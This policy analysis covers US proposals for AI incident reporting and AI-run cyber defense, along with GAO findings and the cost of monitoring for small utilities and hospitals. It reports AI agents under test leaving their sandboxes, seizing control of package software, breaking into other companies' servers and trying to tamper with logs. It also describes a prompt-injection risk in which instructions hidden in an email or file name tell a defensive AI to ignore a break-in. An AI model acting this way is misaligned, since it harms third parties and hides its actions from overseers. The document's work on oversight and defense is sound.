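Gemini's break-ins fit none of the four situations in California's law. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and there is no sign that Gemini deceived Google. Google was therefore probably right that the law did not require disclosure. The SAFE AI Act is more likely to cover the case, since Jacobs mentioned models that break out of tests and hack other companies.

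OpenAI's case has a better chance of meeting California's fourth condition, because its agents tried to tamper with logs during a test meant to measure hacking, not deception. California would still have to show that this revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk, which OpenAI could dispute. If the 15 days started on July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, the report would have been due on August 4. OpenAI had publicly disclosed the break-in two weeks earlier.

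An earlier reporting trigger would have been much more useful. Late on July 4, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of OpenAI's shared package software. If that had been reportable within 72 hours, OpenAI would have had to tell the government by late on July 7, the day it resumed its tests. The agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers by July 11, so a regulator would have had about three days to ask whether OpenAI had really closed the route to the internet.

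The FRONTIER Act comes closer to this. Its 72-hour reporting duty includes triggers that do not require harm, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. This could produce too many reports, especially if the "tens of thousands" of possible incidents that two senators mentioned in October are real. Congress could limit urgent reports to cases where a model leaves its sandbox or takes control of a system it was not supposed to touch, and let developers report lesser violations in batches every few months.

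The law would also need to cover contractors such as Irregular. If the duty falls only on developers and the deadline runs from when the developer learns of an incident, a contractor could know about it for weeks before the deadline starts to run. Requiring contractors to tell the developer within a day would prevent that delay.

None of these measures clearly guarantees that the public would learn what happened. It is reasonable to keep a report confidential at first, because it may identify a victim that wants privacy or describe a flaw that others could exploit. The case for confidentiality weakens once the flaw is repaired, and a regulator could then publish what happened and which developer was responsible, without naming the victim.

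### Burlison's objection about speed

Burlison doubts that rules can keep up with AI if they take two or three years to develop. CIRCIA's reporting rule, still unfinished more than four years after the law passed, supports his view.

Much of that delay came from leaving important decisions to an agency. California instead wrote its main definitions and deadlines into SB 53. The governor signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect about three months later. But this was the legislature's second attempt. Wiener had introduced a stricter bill in February 2024, which the governor vetoed that September, so the whole effort took nearly two years.

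California's experience also lends some support to Burlison's argument about changing technology. Ziosi and colleagues note that risks which were hypothetical when SB 53 passed are now documented concerns, including models that exploit unknown flaws and get into outside databases. SB 53 concentrates on mass casualties and enormous losses, so it misses most of the smaller intrusions that followed. That is a reason to lower the reporting threshold, but it does not show that California would have been better off without the law, which at least requires frameworks that outsiders can read.

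Numbers in a law are especially likely to become outdated. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. After three years, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today would need about 4 × 10²⁴. Its developer could stay far below the threshold while building an equally dangerous model.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, praises the FRONTIER Act for leaving today's technical safety standards out of the statute, where they could become "at best quantitatively misguided and at worst non-applicable". It also thinks models may stop being the right thing to regulate, because a company that customizes or deploys a model can change the model's behavior. Congress could later replace the parts of the bill that depend on model size, but if it is as slow as Burlison says, it may not do so in time.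 It could instead let an agency adjust the threshold within limits, or make the threshold expire after two years unless the agency renews it.

Lawmakers can also define a duty by the outcome it requires. For example, a law could require developers to keep models under test out of computers whose owners have not agreed to the test. That duty would still make sense if developers replaced today's sandboxes with something different, while a rule requiring a particular kind of firewall might not. The duty of care in the Senate draft is similarly adaptable, since what counts as reasonable care can change with the technology.

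The drawback of an outcome duty is that a small developer may not know whether its precautions are good enough until a regulator or court decides. An agency could reduce that uncertainty by publishing examples of acceptable precautions and updating them often, without making them the only way to comply. An outcome duty also depends on someone noticing the outcome. Most victims of the known test intrusions apparently didn't notice them, so developers would need to keep complete logs and search them regularly.

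Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting too early can entrench bad policy and acting too late can leave people exposed. Reporting duties are a sensible place to start because they produce evidence even if lawmakers later change the other rules. If Congress waits three years to require reports, it will have three fewer years of incidents to learn from when it writes the other rules.

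### What House Democrats plan for 2027

The new Democratic majority could take up these proposals in January. Johnson reports that Democrats at the hearing promised to investigate AI companies, particularly the cybersecurity practices of those that test frontier models with advanced hacking abilities. They also promised new regulatory constraints in response to the intrusions. Johnson does not report which companies they would call first or when hearings would begin.

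An investigation could fill important gaps in the public record. The companies have published much more about the intrusions they disclosed than about the cases they considered too minor to mention. Members could ask how many times models have left their sandboxes, who approved running them without the usual safeguards, and what staff did after each alert. They could also ask Google who decided against a public announcement. The answers would help Congress decide where to set a reporting threshold, which the SAFE AI Act's sponsors will need to do in any case.

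If the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, does not pass by early January, it will expire with this Congress, and Obernolte and Trahan would have to reintroduce it. The SAFE AI Act has not yet been introduced, and its sponsors can introduce it in the new Congress. Beyer said they were working with the relevant committees and still wanted comments from experts. Both bills have Republican sponsors, which will matter in the Senate and at the White House.

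Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI. That result doesn't show whether they want the government or the companies to write the rules, or whether they think a federal law should override state laws. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert and former Walmart executive, told Newsweek there seemed to be support in both parties for safety requirements, possibly including independent testing and reports on frameworks and incidents.

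## AI-run detection and response, and who can afford it

New duties for AI developers would do little about criminals who run downloaded models on their own machines, so organizations will still have to catch many intruders themselves. Sam Rubin told the subcommittees that "there's just too much data, and it's moving too fast for humans alone". He wants security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's systems for attacks, to use AI that finds, contains and stops intrusions by itself. White reports that Rubin sees growing awareness of such tools but too little adoption.

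Before the recent attacks by AI agents, Rubin (2023) had told another House panel that AI was improving cyber defense. His employer sells tools for this purpose, including Cortex XDR, which detects and responds to attacks, and a service called Continuous Frontier AI Defense. Both appear beside Dekel and Fakterman's *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (2026), an article from his team at Unit 42.

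### How fast attacks move

In the fastest quarter of intrusions among Unit 42's own cases, attackers took data within 72 minutes, down from 285 minutes a year earlier. The sample covered more than 750 major cases in over 50 countries between October 2024 and September 2025, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026*.

These cases are not typical of all attacks. Unit 42 (2026) describes its clients as large organizations whose security teams had asked for outside help, so the sample leaves out attacks that a victim's own staff stopped. Three-quarters of the intruders also took longer than 72 minutes. On the other hand, the sample ended more than a year before the hearing, and attackers have had much better AI agents since.

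An AI-driven attack can send one input every 1.4 seconds, while a person typically takes 23.9 seconds, according to newer Unit 42 figures in The Jerusalem Post's *AI cyberattacks are 1600% faster than humans, Palo Alto Networks reveals*. The AI is about 17 times as fast at entering commands, but a whole intrusion may not speed up as much, because an attacker also has to wait for scans and downloads to finish.

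*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete case in which an attacker used AI agents to breach a company's network. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the attack took less than 10 hours and would previously have taken weeks. One case can't show how common such attacks are, though OpenAI's agents moved through Hugging Face's systems at a similar pace.

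Unit 42 said in August that AI had shifted the balance of power from defenders to attackers (Kapko, 2026, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*). The National Academies, which advise the government on science and sell no security products, reached a similar conclusion about the near term. Their *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* attributes the attackers' advantage to AI reducing the time, expertise and effort an attack requires.

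A defender's chance of stopping an attack depends on how fast the attacker moves and how long an alert waits for someone to read it. An intruder who gets in at 2 am and needs 72 minutes to steal the data will have it by 3:12, so staff who arrive at 8 am can only investigate what happened.

### How AI-run defense works

Computers keep logs, records of events such as a login, an opened file or a connection to another machine. A defense system copies logs from across an organization into one place and converts them to a common format. It then compares each event with known signs of attack and with the normal activity of the person or machine involved.

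Suppose someone logs in to a payroll clerk's account at 2 am. That is an anomaly, a departure from the usual pattern, but the clerk may be working late. Ten minutes later the account opens 4,000 files, and the clerk's laptop connects to a server that nobody in the organization has contacted before. The system joins the three alerts into one incident because they involve the same account and laptop within a few minutes. Each event could be innocent, but together they look much more like theft.

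The system can then cut the laptop's connections to everything except the security team's tools, disable the clerk's account and block the unfamiliar server. These steps contain the intruder, but people still have to find out how the intruder got in and repair the damage.

Security software has used simpler kinds of AI for decades. GAO says generative AI lets scanning tools account for newly discovered vulnerabilities and lets defenders quickly work through large amounts of network information.

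AI-driven attacks may also be detectable from how the agents behave. Dekel and Fakterman found that the attackers' agents used standard tools but left distinct traces. Speed could be one such trace, since a person does not type a command every 1.4 seconds. However, more and more legitimate users also have AI agents. Greig and Smalley (2026) report in *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* that several US banks have said they cannot tell whether an AI agent in an account is rogue or working for the customer.

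Evidence of an attack is often available before anyone acts on it. According to *Improving National Security Through Secure AI* (2025), Rubin's company, Palo Alto Networks, found logs that could have alerted the defenders in 70 percent of the incidents covered by its 2025 report. This supports his argument that people miss signals in the data. But an investigator who already knows about a break-in can find the relevant entries much more easily than an analyst watching everything at once.

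### A million events a day

An example with invented numbers shows how hard the analyst's job is. Suppose an organization has 10,000 computers that each produce 100 events a day, a million in total. Two intruders, on different computers, each cause five hostile events. A detector catches 90 percent of hostile events and wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 harmless ones.

The detector will flag nine of the ten hostile events, along with about 1,000 harmless ones. More than 99 percent of its alarms are therefore false, even though it classifies 99.9 percent of harmless events correctly. This is a base-rate problem, in which hostile events are so rare that even a tiny error rate on harmless events produces far more false alarms than real ones. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each alarm, the organization needs 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts every day.

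The organization could make the detector less sensitive, but it would then miss more attacks. The table supposes how many it would miss.

| Harmless events wrongly flagged | Hostile events caught | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 of 10 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7 of 10 | About 10 | 41% |
| 1 in 1 million | 4 of 10 | About 1 | 80% |

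Joining alerts works much better. Suppose the organization keeps the sensitive detector but treats a computer as compromised only after three alarms in one day. If false alarms are spread randomly, only one or two of the 10,000 computers will reach three by chance. Each intruder causes five hostile events on one computer and will set off at least three alarms about 99 percent of the time. The staff then have three or four incidents to examine, about two of them real, instead of 1,000 alarms.

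Real systems do worse than this, because false alarms tend to cluster. A technician who updates 500 computers may set off several alarms on each. An attacker can also stay below the limit by using many computers or working slowly. And attackers can learn what a product misses by testing against it, as the AI agents were doing in the June case GAO described.

### When the system should act alone

If the system in this example isolated a computer after every alarm, it would disconnect nearly a tenth of the organization's computers each day, causing an outage. With the three-alarm rule, it would wrongly isolate one or two. Stopping two intruders justifies that disruption, as long as the computers are ordinary office laptops.

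A mistake does much more harm if the computer displays a hospital's medication records or controls the chemicals at a water plant. Attackers could also trigger alarms to make the system lock out the staff. The organization therefore has to decide for each machine what the system may do without permission, and it should favor actions that are quick to reverse.

How soon a person can respond also matters. If an analyst can check an incident within five minutes, the organization loses little by waiting for approval, even against an attacker who needs only 72 minutes. At night, with nobody on duty, the wait may outlast the attack. Automatic action is therefore most useful to organizations with few staff, which are also the least able to notice and undo its mistakes. One compromise is to let the system isolate office computers at night but only phone someone about the machines that run a plant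 or hospital ward.

OpenAI's staff let the June alert pass. An automatic pause would have lost the company only a few hours of testing.

### What GAO found

GAO published *AI and Cybersecurity* (GAO-27-108458) on November 20, 2026. GAO staff reviewed research and agency documents, interviewed people from agencies, universities and industry, and held a multiday meeting of experts. These methods are good for identifying the problems practitioners encounter, but they don't measure how well particular products work.

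GAO's two examples of AI-assisted attacks call for different defenses. Basic precautions would have stopped much of the February campaign. The June case involved code built to get past security products, so a defender would need to notice what the code does once it is running.

The report finds that AI makes defenders' tools, teams and operations more efficient, but it also finds serious limits. No widely accepted criteria exist for judging how good generative AI is at attack or defense, and the tools are difficult to test, according to GAO's summary. A hospital that wants to buy one may therefore have only the seller's figure for how often it raises false alarms, the number that matters most in the example above.

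Generative AI is also a new target for attackers. For example, an intruder could hide instructions in an email or file name, hoping the AI will read them as commands and ignore the break-in. GAO's experts also listed poor data, threats to privacy, cost, a shortage of AI skills and the difficulty of connecting new tools to existing systems.

GAO offers 16 policy options, grouped under four goals:

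- closing gaps in cybersecurity guidance and practice
- filling gaps in research
- governing AI tools from purchase through use
- strengthening the workforce

It calls them a menu of alternatives, so they are not recommendations. Three of them would directly limit the automatic response that Rubin wants.

Policymakers could require a person to approve consequential actions that an AI system initiates. A narrow definition of "consequential" would limit the conflict with Rubin's advice. If the term covers shutting down a treatment plant but not isolating an office laptop, the system can still act quickly in most cases.

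Policymakers could restrict autonomous AI in consequential functions until it is certified, and do the same for nondeterministic AI, which may respond differently to identical inputs. Certification would help buyers, but it requires agreed criteria, which GAO says are missing. Defenders could wait years for those criteria while attackers remain free to use any AI.

An organization could keep fixed rules or manual procedures as a fallback in case its AI fails or behaves unexpectedly. This is sensible for any critical system, but it only works if staff still know how to do the job by hand. GAO separately suggests maintaining those skills.

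Another option is research on identity management for AI agents, which could help banks tell a customer's agent from an intruder's. GAO also lists better use of basic security practices, which is probably the cheapest option for an organization that hasn't adopted them.

### The cost for a small organization

Keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or about five employees after allowing for holidays and sick leave. If each costs $120,000 a year, a water utility serving 3,000 households would pay $600,000 a year, or $200 per household.

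The utility could instead hire a company that monitors many clients' systems. At an assumed $15 a month for each of 60 computers, this would cost $10,800 a year, less than $4 per household. AI helps make this price possible by handling routine alarms and letting each analyst cover many clients. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) also describes AI as a way for overstretched security teams to improve detection and response.

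Even with cheap monitoring, someone at the utility still has to answer the phone at 2 am and know which machines are safe to disconnect. Many older industrial controllers can't run security software at all, so the company would have to watch the network traffic around them. A small hospital has a similar problem with medical devices, and disconnecting one by mistake could delay a patient's care.

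When the Federal Communications Commission offered $200 million in 2024 for cybersecurity at schools and libraries, applicants asked for $3.7 billion.

After a break-in, a small organization may also have trouble finding investigators. *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (Jones, 2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks' researchers think security teams will need structural changes to handle the workload. Large companies often pay in advance for priority, so if experts are scarce, a school district that first calls during an attack will probably wait longest.

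### Mace's case for private leadership

Nancy Mace's suggestion that private organizations may have to lead on safeguards has a sound practical basis. Private companies write most of the software, own much of the country's infrastructure and see a large share of attacks. Whitmore (2025), then Palo Alto Networks' chief security intelligence officer, told Congress that the company protected more than 70,000 organizations. A company that size can detect a new technique at one client and update the others' defenses within minutes. A federal agency that learns of the attack from a report filed three days later can't respond as quickly.

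But Whitmore also said that the company supported 97 of the 100 largest US companies by revenue, the customers best able to pay. It also works with smaller operators, but no security company can make much money from a utility with 60 computers and no one to run its products. The National Academies say the basic level of security has to rise "across society", which won't happen in a market where security companies focus on the customers with the largest budgets.

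Some companies and volunteers help organizations that can't pay full price. In 2024 Microsoft offered small rural hospitals discounts of up to 75 percent on security products, and volunteers from the DEF CON hacker conference began working with a handful of water utilities. But a company can end its discounts whenever it chooses, and volunteers cannot watch tens of thousands of water systems every night.

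Mace's view is compatible with public funding. A state can pay private companies to protect its small organizations and get a better price by buying for all of them together. New York did this in 2022, when it set aside $30 million for shared services that included detection and response software for counties.

### Federal agencies and CISA's cuts

Plummer recommended giving government agencies wider access to AI security tools, according to White. An agency may lack access because it has no money, a tool has not passed federal security review, or a developer limits who can use its strongest model. Congress can help with all three, but more tools may not be the main thing agencies need. Palo Alto Networks says the federal government already has cybersecurity contracts with more than 700 vendors. As a large vendor, the company has an interest in replacing smaller ones, but GAO's experts also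 found integration difficult. Agencies would need to retire some old tools and have staff who can run the new ones.

CISA's staff fell from about 3,400 to about 2,400 in 2025, and that year the administration proposed cutting almost $500 million from the agency's budget of roughly $3 billion. The White House said the cuts would return CISA to its core mission of defending federal networks and critical infrastructure and end "weaponization and waste", a reference mainly to the agency's work on misinformation. CISA has since resumed hiring.

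The administration has also moved responsibility toward the states. In a March 2025 executive order, it said that state and local governments, and even individuals, are best placed to manage preparedness for risks including cyberattacks. That September, CISA stopped funding a national center that had given state and local governments mostly free monitoring and threat warnings. The center began charging membership fees. CISA said it would support these governments directly through grants, free tools and regional advisers.

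A reasonable argument for this approach is that a state knows its own utilities and can arrange help that suits them. But detection gets cheaper and better when one system serves many clients. If each town has to buy its own, the smallest will pay the highest prices or go without. States that buy centrally, as New York did for its counties, can avoid much of this problem. Poorer states may not be able to, and their water plants face the same foreign attackers.

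In August, the government's top information security official warned that computer systems nationwide needed stronger defenses, according to Claims Journal's *AI Risks Require Tougher Cyber Defenses, Top US Officials Warn* (2026). On November 17, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, for a national effort against AI-enabled threats. Greig and Smalley quote the senators' warning that AI helps attackers exploit flaws "faster than many organizations can respond".

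Congress could meet part of that need without making CISA watch every utility's network. In 2023 the agency began a pilot that gave critical infrastructure operators a commercial security service, with a focus on health care, water and schools. The service blocked connections to known malicious websites, which is far simpler than AI-run response. A larger program could pay for full monitoring in the same way, and Congress could make vendors disclose their false-alarm rates as a condition of the contract. The program would also need to pay for someone to take the call at night, perhaps one person shared by several neighboring utilities.
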